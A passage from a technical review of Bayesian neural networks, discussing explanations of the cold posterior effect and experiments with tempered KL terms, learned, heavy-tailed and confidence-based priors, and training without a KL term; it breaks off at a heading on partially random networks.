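HMC's advantage disappeared on corrupted images, where it did no better than a single SGD network and six points worse than the deep ensemble. This seems to be because individual samples, even from the exact posterior, fit the training data less well than the peak does. Averaging compensates for this on clean test images because the samples make different errors, but noise in the images can make them all fail together.

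Izmailov and colleagues tested this with a small fully connected network on MNIST. When they added strong noise to the test images, an SGD network was right about 60% of the time, while a single HMC sample was right about 20% of the time. Cooling the posterior to $T=0.001$ closed the gap between HMC and SGD, but changing the prior's scale did not. This result supports using a cold posterior for a reason other than poor sampling. However, it concerns inputs unlike the training data, and the ordinary posterior isn't guaranteed to predict well on those unless the model describes them too.

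HMC was still slightly better than the deep ensemble at using low confidence to detect images from a different dataset. Its confidence therefore remained useful as a warning even where its accuracy fell.

### Data augmentation and the cold posterior effect

The two studies disagree about temperature, and augmentation explains much of the disagreement. Wenzel and colleagues randomly flipped and shifted the CIFAR-10 training images, while Izmailov and colleagues left them unaltered. To test the difference directly, Izmailov and colleagues reran the other group's code with and without augmentation. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, with filter response normalisation, which does not:

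| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped when the training images were augmented and hurt when they were not, whichever normalisation the network used. Augmentation raised accuracy by about one point for the ordinary posterior ($T=1$) and by six to nine points at $T=0.1$.

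Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test, with a less clear result. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, accuracy was 87.8% at $T=0.019$ and 87.1% at $T=1$, while the negative log-likelihood was the same. They called this "slightly inconclusive" and relied on the CNN-LSTM, which had never used augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues later cast doubt on the CNN-LSTM result. They got 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$ from the same code with its default settings. When they used HMC at temperatures from 0.03 to 10, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood.

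Why augmentation should call for a lower temperature is a question of counting. Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from a simple problem, estimating the mean of some numbers that have variance $\sigma^2$ around it. Suppose we replace each number with $B$ copies and add separate noise of variance $a^2$ to each copy. The copies of one number share its original error, so they are not independent examples. If we treat them as independent anyway, tempering at

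$$T^* = \frac{a^2 + B\sigma^2}{a^2+\sigma^2}$$

gives exactly the right posterior. With $\sigma^2=1$, $a^2=0.25$ and $B=100$, this is 80.2, so the 100 copies should count as about 1.25 examples.

This temperature is above 1 only because the calculation counts all the copies. Standard samplers count only the $n$ original images, however often each one is altered. The same correction then becomes $T^*/B$, which is 0.80 here, so the posterior is cold. Bachmann and colleagues therefore treat hot and cold posteriors as two descriptions of the same thing.

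In this toy problem the copies contain no new information about the mean. A weight of 1.25 on copies with variance 1.25 gives the same precision as one original. With images, however, a flipped photograph can give a network information that the original did not. How much it adds should depend on the network. If the network's output is the same for both versions, the second adds nothing and the two should count as one.

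Bachmann and colleagues tested this prediction with group convolutions, layers that respond in a corresponding way when an image is flipped or turned by 90 degrees. When they added 90-degree rotations to the usual augmentation, the best temperature fell considerably for an ordinary ResNet-20 but hardly changed for one with group convolutions. They then built a network that was almost insensitive to its augmentations, and it did nearly as well at the ordinary temperature as at its best one. With random rotations by 10 degrees, to which this network was sensitive, it needed cooling again. They also found the same best temperature whether they tempered only the likelihood or the prior as well, which suggests that the likelihood is the source of the problem.

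Wenzel and colleagues instead interpret augmentation as averaging each image's log-likelihood over random alterations, which implies that the count should stay at $n$. Nabarro and colleagues built augmentation into a proper likelihood by averaging the network's outputs over the altered images, but the cold posterior effect remained. Bachmann and colleagues reply that this model reverses the real process by treating the altered images as the source of the originals. The experiments with group convolutions are good evidence that the amount of new information matters, but they don't show how to calculate the right temperature for an ordinary network in advance.

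### Curated labels and assumed label noise

Aitchison's theory puts the undercounting in the labels instead of the images. Suppose that several people label each photograph and that the collection keeps only those on which all of them agree. If $S$ people choose independently, the probability that they all choose $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x,w)^S .$$

Each label in such a collection provides as much evidence as $S$ ordinary labels, but the usual likelihood includes it only once. The correct posterior for the remaining photographs therefore has a temperature of $1/S$.

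A related explanation is that the likelihood assumes more noise than the labels contain, regardless of why the labels are clean. In regression, the simplest case, raising a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance $\sigma_y^2$ to the power $1/T$ gives a Gaussian with noise variance $T\sigma_y^2$. If a model assumes a variance of 1 and the true value is 0.1, tempering at $T=0.1$ corrects the mistake. Zhang reports that Adlam and colleagues (2020) found the cold posterior effect in Gaussian process regression, where inference is exact.

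A classifier has no noise variance to set, but tempering sharpens its likelihood in a similar way. In a problem with two classes, a probability of $\theta$ becomes

$$\theta' = \frac{\theta^{1/T}}{\theta^{1/T}+(1-\theta)^{1/T}} .$$

At $T=0.1$, a probability of 60% becomes 98%. Zhang shows that the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior for this sharper likelihood, provided that the prior is also multiplied by $\theta^{1/T}+(1-\theta)^{1/T}$ for every training input. At $T=0.1$ this factor is 0.904 for a prediction of 99% and 0.006 for a prediction of 60%, so the new prior gives much more weight to networks that are confident on the training inputs, whether or not they are right.

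This makes tempering formally Bayesian, but it requires a prior that depends on the training inputs. The result holds for every positive temperature, so the choice of $T$ still needs a separate justification, such as knowledge that the labels are clean.

When Aitchison tested the curation theory by adding wrong labels to the data, the cold posterior effect weakened. This result agrees with the theory, but it would also follow if the likelihood assumed too much noise. Almost any account of the effect would predict some weakening, because a sharper posterior fits wrong labels more closely.

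In the runs without augmentation, CIFAR-10 had the same clean labels and the networks used the same likelihood, yet $T=1$ beat $T=0.1$. Clean labels alone therefore do not produce a large effect in this network. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* offers a way to reconcile the results. Averaging an image's log-likelihood over $K$ altered copies raises the likelihood of each copy to the power $1/K$, which makes it softer. Augmentation thus increases the noise the model assumes, and cooling reduces it again. Kapoor and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also replaced the usual likelihood with one that lets the user specify how noisy the labels are. With this likelihood, networks at $T=1$ matched or outperformed tempered ones.

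Noci and colleagues (2021) studied curation, augmentation and the prior together. Bachmann and colleagues, who all took part in that study, cite it as showing that augmentation led to the cold posterior effect in a variety of settings, that the prior mattered when data were scarce, and that the effect could also arise without augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had already seen a hint that the prior matters when data are scarce. As they reduced the number of IMDB reviews, the posterior at $T=1$ got worse much faster than a MAP estimate with the same prior. On CIFAR-10, however, reducing the data hurt the MAP estimate more. No single cause accounts for all of these results.

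### Does the effect always mean underfitting?

Zhang and three co-authors argued in 2024 that none of these causes matters unless it makes the posterior underfit. By their definition, a posterior underfits if another posterior has a lower loss on both the training and the test data. A temperature below 1 always reduces the average training loss of individual draws, so if it also improves test predictions, the original posterior underfits by this definition.

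The claim is correct given the definition, but it doesn't identify a cause because it is compatible with every explanation above. It also doesn't imply that the averaged predictions fit the training data badly, since the definition uses the losses of individual draws.

Zhang's more useful results show which modelling mistakes lead to which temperatures. In linear regression with exact inference, the best temperature was below 1 when the assumed noise was too high and above 1 when it was too low. A wrong likelihood can therefore cause overfitting as well as underfitting, so saying that the model is wrong isn't enough to explain underfitting. The cold posterior effect was much weaker with 50 data points than with 5.

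Zhang also shows that $T=1$ is the best temperature, at least locally, if updating the posterior with one new example, averaged over all the examples that might have come next, would leave its fit to the old training data unchanged. If the update would improve that fit, a slightly lower temperature improves test predictions. This condition helps explain the regression result, since one more example hardly changes a posterior already based on 50.

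For the average test loss of individual draws, $L(w)$, the effect of tempering has an even simpler form. Write $\hat L(w)$ for the average training loss and $\lambda$ for $1/T$. Then at $T=1$

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[L(w)] = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(n\hat L(w),\,L(w)\big),$$

where the expectation and the covariance are over draws from the posterior. Tempering helps most when the draws that do well on the training data are also the ones that do well on test data. Useful augmentation should increase this covariance, because a network that handles shifted and flipped images is more likely to handle new ones. In a small convolutional network on MNIST, standard augmentation did strengthen the effect. Zhang then scrambled the pixels of the training images with a fixed permutation, which destroys the local features that the test images still have, and the derivative became positive. Tempering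 now made the draws worse.

All of this applies to tempered posteriors. Cold posteriors also strengthen the prior as the temperature falls, so the training loss doesn't necessarily fall. This difference may explain why findings on network size conflict. Wenzel and colleagues used cold posteriors and found that deeper and wider fully connected networks needed lower temperatures. Zhang used tempered posteriors and found that the effect was weaker in larger convolutional networks.

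### Sampling since 2025

Newer samplers have made the ordinary posterior look more competitive. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, collect results for networks with up to 73 million sampled weights, and for a language model with eight billion weights, of which 218 million were sampled. On CIFAR-10, sampling a ResNet-18 gave an accuracy of 91% and a negative log-likelihood of 0.26, compared with 90% and 0.30 for a deep ensemble. For a vision transformer with 22 million weights, accuracy was 77% with either method, but sampling lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.99 to 0.77. Sampling made the language model better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but raised its loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40.

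Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the cold posterior effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and they deny that the posterior itself is flawed. They openly argue for sampling, and the first two comparisons use a sampler from their own group. An accuracy of 90% is low for a ResNet-18 ensemble on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the baseline was trained without the usual augmentation. If so, these results extend those of Izmailov and colleagues to larger networks but add no evidence about training with augmentation. The new samplers are much less exhaustive than HMC. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a chain takes roughly as much computation as the optimisation that precedes it, and they acknowledge that in high dimensions a chain explores only its own neighbourhood.

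Temperature still matters when sampling improves. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) modifies a standard stochastic-gradient sampler and compares the two versions on CIFAR-10 and several related test sets. The modified version did better at every temperature tried, including those below 1. Sampling error can therefore contribute to a poor result at $T=1$ without being the whole reason that cooling helps.

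The effect also appears outside image classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), Bayesian networks learned to play simple video games by Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the future reward of each action. Performance rose as the temperature fell across the five temperatures tested. Nobody labels or curates data in this setting, so Aitchison's explanation cannot apply. The likelihood is still a plausible cause, because Q-learning computes its targets partly from the network's own predictions, and errors in such targets are not the independent noise that a standard likelihood assumes.

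### Wide weights with precise predictions

The HMC samples are the most direct evidence that mean-field collapse comes from the approximation. Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights had about the same standard deviation across the samples as under the prior, which was 0.45 for the ResNet-20. Independent noise of only 0.129 kept IVON's ResNet-20 at chance throughout training, yet the HMC network reached 89.6% accuracy. In the exact posterior, the weights vary together in ways that preserve the function the network computes, which independent weights cannot do.

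The mean-field network in the same study did not collapse, and its 86.5% accuracy was higher than SGD's. But its training started from SGD's weights, with variances a twentieth of the prior's, and ran for only 300 passes. As with IVON, the result may depend on stopping well before the variances reached their best values.

Results on small regression problems support the same conclusion. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on five of the data sets that Wu and colleagues had used, also with one hidden layer of 50 units. HMC matched or beat the variational method that replaces sampling with computed averages. That method has no gradient noise from random weights, so where HMC did better, the gap is more likely to come from the mean-field family than from the optimiser. However, the two studies did not set up their likelihoods in exactly the same way.

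The cold posterior effect has more than one source. It appears in linear regression with an exact posterior when the assumed noise is too large, and data augmentation changes the best temperature even when the sampler stays the same, so part of the effect comes from the assumed model. It is uncertain how large this part is in an image classifier. Izmailov and colleagues left augmentation out of their HMC runs, so the evidence with augmentation comes from stochastic-gradient samplers, whose errors also tend to spread the weights too widely.

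Mean-field inference can itself cause a cold posterior effect, as Odgers and colleagues showed for linear models with the correct prior and likelihood. If cooling improves a mean-field image classifier, it may be removing excess variance from $q$, correcting the weight of the augmented data, or both. Running a near-exact sampler on the same network and augmented images could separate the two, because any improvement from cooling would then come only from the model.

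## Experiments that weaken or replace the prior

If the KL term causes underfitting, weakening it or choosing a better prior should restore the fit. Researchers usually make these changes to get better predictions, but the results also test the explanation. The tests rarely isolate a single cause, because the KL term affects both the means of the weights and the noise around them.

### Multiplying the KL term by a factor

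The simplest change is to multiply the KL term by a factor $T$ below 1, which gives a tempered posterior. The usual way to choose the factor is as follows:

1. Set part of the training data aside for validation.
2. Train a separate network for each factor in a list, such as 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.
3. Average each network's predictions over many weight draws, and compute the negative log-likelihood on the validation data.
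4. Keep the factor that gives the lowest value.

Accuracy is a worse criterion because it doesn't measure underconfidence or overconfidence. The training objective can't be used to choose the factor, because the KL term is never negative and a smaller factor therefore always gives a higher objective.

The linear model with 1,024 weights from the worked example illustrates the effect of varying the factor $T$. The data add a precision of 99 along one direction, and the best mean-field variance is $1/(1+99/(1024\,T))$. The exact posterior variance along that direction is 0.01.

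| Factor on the KL term | Mean-field variance along the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 1/2 | 0.84 |
| 1/10 | 0.51 |
| 1/100 | 0.094 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.010 |
| 1/100,000 | 0.0001 |

Halving the KL term barely improves the variance, multiplying it by 1/1,000 makes the variance almost exactly right, and multiplying it by 1/100,000 makes the variance 100 times too small. The mean prediction rises only from 0.99 to 1.00 times the least-squares prediction.

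Published factors cover much the same range. Wenzel and colleagues list 1/2 and 1/10 for Guodong Zhang and colleagues (2018), 1/5 and 1/10 for Osawa and colleagues (2019), and values from 0.001 down to 0.00001 for Ashukha and colleagues (2020). Osawa and colleagues got their factors by counting each image five or ten times to allow for data augmentation, not to address prior dominance. Because the factors differ so much, two papers' results for "variational inference" may come from optimising very different objectives.

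In *BALI*, Kurle, Klushyn and Herbrich (2024) tried three factors when training networks with Bayes by Backprop, and found that a large factor led to underfitting and a small one to overconfidence. The networks had three hidden layers of 256 units, or about 130,000 weights, and one of the three toy problems had only 32 training points. The results are shown in plots without scores, so it is hard to judge how well the best factor worked. Their own method, which treats each layer as a linear regression and infers its weights exactly, fitted the same data closely and stayed uncertain elsewhere. This shows that a network of this shape can avoid the trade-off, although their method also uses a different kind of prior.

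### Losing the bound on the evidence

Because the ordinary ELBO is a lower bound on the log evidence, it is useful for choosing between priors or architectures without validation data. A model with higher evidence gave the observed data a higher probability in advance. With $T$ below 1 the bound no longer holds. Over all possible distributions $q$, the maximum of the tempered objective is

$$T\log\int p(D\mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w)\,dw,$$

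which is never smaller than the log evidence.

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the prior's probability lies on weights that fit the data with log-likelihood $L$, and all other weights fit far worse. The log evidence is then about $L + \log f$, and the maximum of the tempered objective is about $L + T\log f$. If $\log f = -1{,}000$, the rarity of good weights under the prior lowers the log evidence by 1,000 nats, but with $T = 0.001$ it lowers the tempered maximum by only 1 nat. The tempered objective would therefore favour a model that fits 10 nats better even if good weights were far rarer under its prior.

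Zhang replies that the tempered objective still corresponds to a proper ELBO, but for the model described earlier, which has a sharper likelihood and a prior that depends on the training inputs. Maximising that model's ELBO gives the same $q$ as maximising the original ELBO with its KL term multiplied by $T$.

This reply only partly restores model selection. The new prior is the old one multiplied by

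$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\int p(y\mid x_i,w)^{1/T}\,dy$$

and divided by a constant $C$ that makes it a proper distribution. The constant doesn't affect the best $q$, but it changes with the temperature and the original prior, so comparing models requires its value. In regression with a fixed noise variance, the product is the same for all weights and $C$ is easy to compute. Tempering then amounts to assuming less noise, and the evidence can guide the choice. In classification, $C$ is an average over the whole prior and is about as hard to compute as the evidence itself.

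### Learning the means and variances of the prior

A more selective approach is to weaken only part of the KL term. Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues (2021), in *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks*, treated the parameters of the prior as unknown. In their main method, each weight has a prior with variance $s^2$ and its own unknown mean, and that mean has a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The best distribution for the unknown mean has a simple formula. Substituting it into the ELBO removes the unknown mean from the training problem, and the result is called a collapsed bound. The penalty for each weight becomes

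$$\frac12\left[\frac{\kappa\mu^2+\sigma^2}{s^2} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2} - \log\kappa\right],$$

where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the prior means are allowed to vary more. Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives the usual KL term. Tomczak and colleagues recommend about 0.05, which makes the pull on $\mu$ twenty times weaker and leaves the pull on $\sigma$ unchanged.

The penalty equals the usual KL term for a prior with the larger variance $s^2/\kappa$, plus an extra penalty of $(1-\kappa)\sigma^2/(2s^2)$ on the noise. With $\kappa = 0.05$, the means can spread out as if the prior variance were $20s^2$, but an unused weight's noise variance returns only to $s^2$. The method therefore both weakens the prior and limits the noise. Its bound is looser than the ordinary ELBO with the wider prior, so its success can't come from approximating that model's evidence more accurately.

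Tomczak and colleagues compared several versions on MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 400 units. These are the test results:

| Training | Negative log-likelihood | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ELBO | 0.094 | 2.42% |
| KL term halved | 0.092 | 2.43% |
| Learned prior variances | 0.068 | 2.13% |
| Learned prior means | 0.047 | 1.34% |
| Both learned | 0.049 | 1.45% |
| Ordinary prior, fixed weight noise | 0.052 | 1.67% |

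Halving the whole KL term made almost no difference, as in the linear model. Learning the means of the prior cut the negative log-likelihood in half, but fixing the variance of the weight noise reduced it nearly as much without changing the prior. If that run used the same prior variance, the prior still pulled on the weight means at full strength, so most of the underfitting in this network must have come from excess noise.

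An experiment with a smaller network supports this reading. Tomczak and colleagues trained a network with one layer of 50 ReLU units on 200 house-price records from Boston Housing, and only four units ended up modelling the data. Removing the other units one at a time lowered the test negative log-likelihood. These unused units had been adding noise to the predictions because their output weights were small but not zero. With learned prior means, the biases of unused units moved to about −2. A ReLU unit with a strongly negative bias usually outputs zero, so the noise in its incoming weights has little effect on the predictions. The ordinary KL term penalizes such a large bias too heavily.

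The gains were larger in deep image classifiers. This table gives test error in per cent:

| Network | Data | Deterministic | Ordinary ELBO | Learned prior variances | Learned prior means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 15.3 | 22.9 | 20.2 | 13.3 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 47.9 | 59.5 | 53.8 | 40.4 |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-18 | STL-10 | 29.3 | 66.6 | 64.9 | 39.8 |
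| AlexNet | STL-10 | 35.7 | 78.3 | 74.4 | 56.0 |
| ShuffleNet | STL-10 | 41.4 | 73.7 | 46.4 | 34.8 |

Learning the means of the prior did better than the ordinary ELBO in every row and better than deterministic training in four of the six. The two exceptions are both on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. Fitting them perfectly improves the log-likelihood by about 11,500 nats over uniform guessing, a tenth of the possible gain on CIFAR-10, so a large network's posterior can move only a little from its prior before the KL penalty outweighs the better fit.

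The deterministic results are weak, with an error of 15.3% on CIFAR-10, about twice that of the smaller ResNet-20 that Wenzel and colleagues trained with SGD. The table is therefore better evidence for comparing the priors with each other than for comparing them with ordinary training.

One result doesn't fit the explanation well. Tomczak and colleagues also learned the prior means by gradient descent on the ordinary ELBO. At the optimum, each prior mean would equal the posterior mean and the pull on $\mu$ would vanish. But a small convolutional network (LeNet) trained this way had a CIFAR-10 error of 28.6%, compared with 28.7% for a fixed prior and 27.6% for the collapsed bound. Either gradient descent moved the prior means too little, or removing the pull on the means is not enough without also limiting the noise.

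The method's main drawback is the need to choose $\kappa$. Tomczak and colleagues found that the value of the bound tracked test performance, so it could guide the choice. But they gave $\kappa$ an exponential prior with rate $5D$, where $D$ is the number of weights. The terms in the bound that involve only $\kappa$ and $D$ then add up to $\frac{D}{2}\log\kappa - 5D\kappa$, which peaks at $\kappa = 0.1$ regardless of the data. The prior on $\kappa$ may therefore largely explain why the bound favored a good value.

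### Centring the prior on trained weights

Another way to remove the pull towards zero is to train the network deterministically and centre the prior on the resulting weights. Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo proposed this method, called MOPED, in 2019. Tomczak and colleagues describe such priors as heuristic. If the deterministic training and the likelihood use the same data, those data are counted twice and the result is not an ordinary posterior. Pretraining on other data avoids this, as in the image experiments of Kim and of Harvey and colleagues.

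Centring the prior on trained weights removes the penalty only for the means. In a large network, narrowing the noise in every weight can still add more to the KL term than a perfect fit would gain in log-likelihood, so the prior must also be narrow. If it is as narrow as the noise that the network tolerates, the penalty disappears, but the user has then largely chosen both the solution and the amount of noise in advance. Good predictions from such a network show that a little noise around trained weights is harmless, but they do little to explain why a prior centred on zero fails.

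### Wider and heavier-tailed priors

A zero-centred Gaussian prior that is too strong can be weakened by making it wider. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, tested this by sampling a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, using 15 prior widths and 16 temperatures. A wider prior makes networks more confident before training, because larger weights give larger outputs, but it made almost no difference after training. At $T=1$ the sampled networks had low confidence at every prior width, while lowering the temperature could raise confidence to 99% even with a prior whose samples did no better than guessing.

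Replacing a Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed one changes the prior's shape instead of its width. At five standard deviations from zero, the log density of a Gaussian prior is 12.5 nats below its peak, compared with 7.1 nats for a Laplace prior with the same standard deviation. A Laplace prior therefore allows a few large weights without loosening the constraint on the rest.

Fortuin and colleagues (2021) based their priors on the weights of networks trained with SGD. Marek and colleagues summarise the results as showing that heavy-tailed or correlated priors could improve Bayesian networks. Zhang cites the same work as evidence that the cold posterior effect sometimes remained with such priors, so the shape of the prior can't fully explain the effect.

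The reinforcement learning experiments in *Priors Matter* test heavy-tailed priors more directly. The researchers first trained ordinary Q-learning networks on 18 tasks and found that the weights of a hidden layer had heavier tails than a Gaussian and that a Laplace distribution fitted them much better. They then replaced the Gaussian prior in their Bayesian agent with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation and changed no other settings. Returns at $T=1$ improved significantly on the MinAtar games, even though they had tuned the settings for the Gaussian prior.

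The researchers also learned a prior from data. For each layer, they fitted a flexible one-dimensional distribution with 11 parameters to the weights of trained networks, excluding any trained on MinAtar games. This prior did better still, and almost closed the gap between $T=1$ and $T=0$ on three of those games (Space Invaders, Freeway and Asterix). It hardly changed the results at $T=0$, where the method finds MAP estimates, so it is probably not just a better regulariser for any kind of training.

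They also tried to correct the likelihood. The agent's prediction errors were not Gaussian in any environment tested, so the researchers fitted a separate error distribution for each game, using a fully trained agent. With these likelihoods, $T=1$ beat $T=0$ on every game except Asterix, where the agent learned nothing. But all of these agents did much worse than those with only a learned prior. The fitted distributions have sharp peaks, which make the loss hard to optimise. A more realistic likelihood can thus remove the cold posterior effect by harming the $T=0$ agent more than the $T=1$ agent, so losing the effect does not by itself show that a model has improved.

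### Priors that favour confident predictions

Since a wide prior on the weights did not make the trained network confident, Marek and colleagues put a prior on its predictions. They started from the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. For a prediction with probabilities $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_K$, its log density is, up to a constant,

$$(\alpha-1)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat y_k .$$

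With $\alpha = 1$, all predictions have the same density. With $\alpha$ below 1, the density is higher when some classes have very small probabilities. The prior applies to the prediction for every training image but does not use the labels.

The plain Dirichlet prior does not work for network weights. Raising one bias in the output layer without limit sends the other classes' probabilities to zero and the density to infinity, so the posterior isn't a valid distribution. Marek and colleagues fixed this with DirClip, which replaces every log probability below some value, such as −10 or −50, with that value.

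They tested it on the augmented CIFAR-10 images without tempering. With $\alpha = 1$, individual samples classified 88% of the training images correctly, and their averaged predictions classified 89% of the test images correctly. Lowering $\alpha$ raised these figures to 99% and almost 94%, close to the results of a cold posterior. The low training accuracy at $\alpha = 1$ confirms that the ordinary posterior was underfitting, and the improvement shows that changing the prior can correct this at $T=1$.

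Sampling was difficult, however. Training from random weights worked only for $\alpha$ above 0.8, and below that accuracy fell to 10%. The prior gives higher probability to confident predictions of any class, so a network that initially favours a wrong class can become more certain of it. To use smaller values of $\alpha$, Marek and colleagues had to start from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

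DirClip can also give a higher density to a prediction split between two classes than to a confident one. In a three-class example with $\alpha = 0.01$, splitting the probability almost evenly between two classes and leaving 0.00002% for the third gives about 300 times the density of assigning 99% to a single class. Networks sampled with a limit of −50 gave most wrong classes log probabilities below that limit. On test images, individual samples gave the correct class a log probability below −10 almost 10% of the time, which samples from a cold posterior never did. Averaging eventually compensates for such errors, but DirClip needed about 200 samples to match the likelihood that the cold posterior reached with about 20.

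Marek and colleagues therefore designed a second prior that rewards confidence itself, with a density proportional to $(\max_k\hat y_k)^{1/T-1}$ for each training image. If the most probable class is the correct one, $y$, multiplying this density by the ordinary likelihood gives

$$\hat y_y^{\,1/T-1}\,\hat y_y = \hat y_y^{\,1/T},$$

which is exactly the cold likelihood. This prior has so many local peaks that they could not sample from it, and they still recommend cold posteriors in practice.

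For a network that classifies the training images correctly, the confidence prior has the same effect as counting each label $1/T$ times. The confidence prior's close match to a cold posterior supports the idea that the usual model overstates the noise in the labels. It doesn't show that the Gaussian prior on the weights is at fault, because Marek and colleagues kept that prior and added the new one to it.

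The results of Marek and colleagues also qualify an earlier finding by Kapoor and colleagues, whose noise-aware method at $T=1$ matched or outperformed tempering. That method approximates a Dirichlet prior and the likelihood together. When Marek and colleagues separated it into a prior and a likelihood and tested each alone, neither matched the cold posterior.

### Comparing functions instead of weights

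A prior on predictions can also replace the weight prior in the KL term. The term then compares the distributions over functions that the prior and $q$ produce, so it no longer distinguishes between weights that compute the same function.

Using a KL term that compares functions instead of weights can make the penalty much smaller. In the earlier example of a prediction that averages $K$ weights, moving from the prior's predictions to the exact posterior's takes about 2.6 nats for any $K$. When the KL term compares weights, a mean-field $q$ over 1,000 weights needs more than 2,000 nats for the same change. If the prior over functions comes from the same network, the divergence between functions cannot exceed the divergence between weights.

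With a different prior, such as a Gaussian process, the divergence can be infinite. For example, a network with a single random weight, $f(x) = wx$, always has an output at $x=2$ that is exactly twice its output at $x=1$. A typical Gaussian process gives this relation probability zero, and the KL divergence is infinite whenever $q$ gives probability one to something that has probability zero under the prior. The same problem affects larger networks. The outputs of a network with $P$ weights at more than $P$ inputs usually lie on a surface with at most $P$ dimensions, whereas a typical Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole space.

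Measuring the divergence at only a few inputs can keep it finite, but the penalty then depends on which inputs the user chooses. A finite value at those inputs does not prove that the full objective is well defined.

### Training without a KL term

In *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) removed the KL term. They started $q$ at the prior and minimised only the expected loss. Whether the noise then shrinks to zero everywhere depends on how $q$ represents it, even though noise can only raise the loss in a model like linear regression.

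For linear regression, write the covariance of $q$ as $SS^\top$, where $S$ is a matrix that training adjusts. The noise adds $\frac{1}{2\sigma_y^2}\sum_i\lVert S^\top x_i\rVert^2$ to the expected loss, and the gradient of this term is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_y^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i x_i^\top S .$$

Every column of this gradient is a combination of training inputs. Gradient descent therefore changes $S$ only along directions in which there are data and leaves the prior's noise in all perpendicular directions. A mean-field $q$ can't do this because it has a single $\sigma$ for each weight. If every weight affects some training prediction, all of the noise disappears. In the worked example with 1,024 weights, the variances would be:

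| Method | Along the data | Perpendicular to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mean-field with the KL term | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Mean-field without the KL term | 0 | 0 |
| Full covariance without the KL term | 0 | 1 |

Wenger and colleagues prove a general version of the last row for linear models with more weights than examples. Among all the distributions that minimise the expected loss, gradient descent finds the one closest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance, provided that it converges to a minimum. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with means $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $s$, the square of this distance is

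$$(\mu-\mu_0)^2 + (\sigma-s)^2 .$$

Shrinking $\sigma$ to zero adds only $s^2$ to it, whereas the KL divergence would become infinite. The prior still affects the result but can't prevent a close fit. A similar theorem covers two-class problems in which a linear model can separate the classes perfectly.

The close fit has a drawback when the data are noisy. In the regression theorem, every draw from $q$ passes exactly through the training points, so the model has no uncertainty about the underlying function there. An exact posterior would keep some, because noisy observations do not fully determine the function. The method can therefore replace underconfidence with overconfidence near the data.

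Without a KL term, many distributions share the lowest expected loss, and the starting distribution determines which of them training reaches. Changing the initial variance here is therefore the same as changing the prior. The starting distribution had a different role in the IVON experiments, where a narrow start may have helped by keeping IVON away from the $q$ that best optimizes its own objective.

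Wenger and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with LeNet and ResNet-34 networks. Its test error was similar to that of deterministic training, and it was consistently among the best-calibrated methods they compared. On heavily corrupted images, it estimated uncertainty better than a deep ensemble did. Training sampled the weights once per step and took as little as 10% more time and memory than ordinary training, although it often needed a lower learning rate and sometimes slightly more passes through the data.

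These results are encouraging but do not come from a fully Bayesian network. Only the input and output layers were random, and for every data set except MNIST the layers between them started from pretrained weights. It is therefore unclear whether removing the KL term would give as good a fit if every layer were random.

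## Experiments that make only some weights random

Many researchers, including Wenger and colleagues, keep most weights deterministic, usually to save memory and computation. This should also reduce underfitting, because a partially stochastic network has fewer sources of noise and fewer terms in its KL sum.

### Less noise and a shorter KL sum

The linear model with 1,024 weights from the worked example makes the effect on noise easy to calculate. Let $k$ of the weights be random, each with the best mean-field variance of 0.91, and keep the others at their MAP values. The mean prediction is then the same for every $k$, but the variance is not:

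| Random weights | Variance along the data | Average variance in perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 11 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| 100 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Exact posterior | 0.01 | 1 |

With eleven random weights, the variance along the data is almost exactly right, but the variance in perpendicular directions is 100 times too small. The training log-likelihood lost to noise falls from 45 nats to about 0.5. Cooling the fully random model to a temperature of 0.011 gives nearly the same two variances, so keeping most weights deterministic is much like cooling in this model.

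The KL term is smaller when fewer weights are random. In the Wide ResNet 28-10, narrowing every weight to a tenth of the prior's width would add 66 million nats, far more than the 115,000 nats of log-likelihood that a perfect fit to CIFAR-10 can gain over uniform guessing. Narrowing only the 6,400 weights of the output layer would add about 12,000. The deterministic weights usually keep ordinary weight decay, so a prior still pulls their values toward zero, but nothing in the objective favours noise in them.

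### Last layers, subnetworks and rank-1 factors

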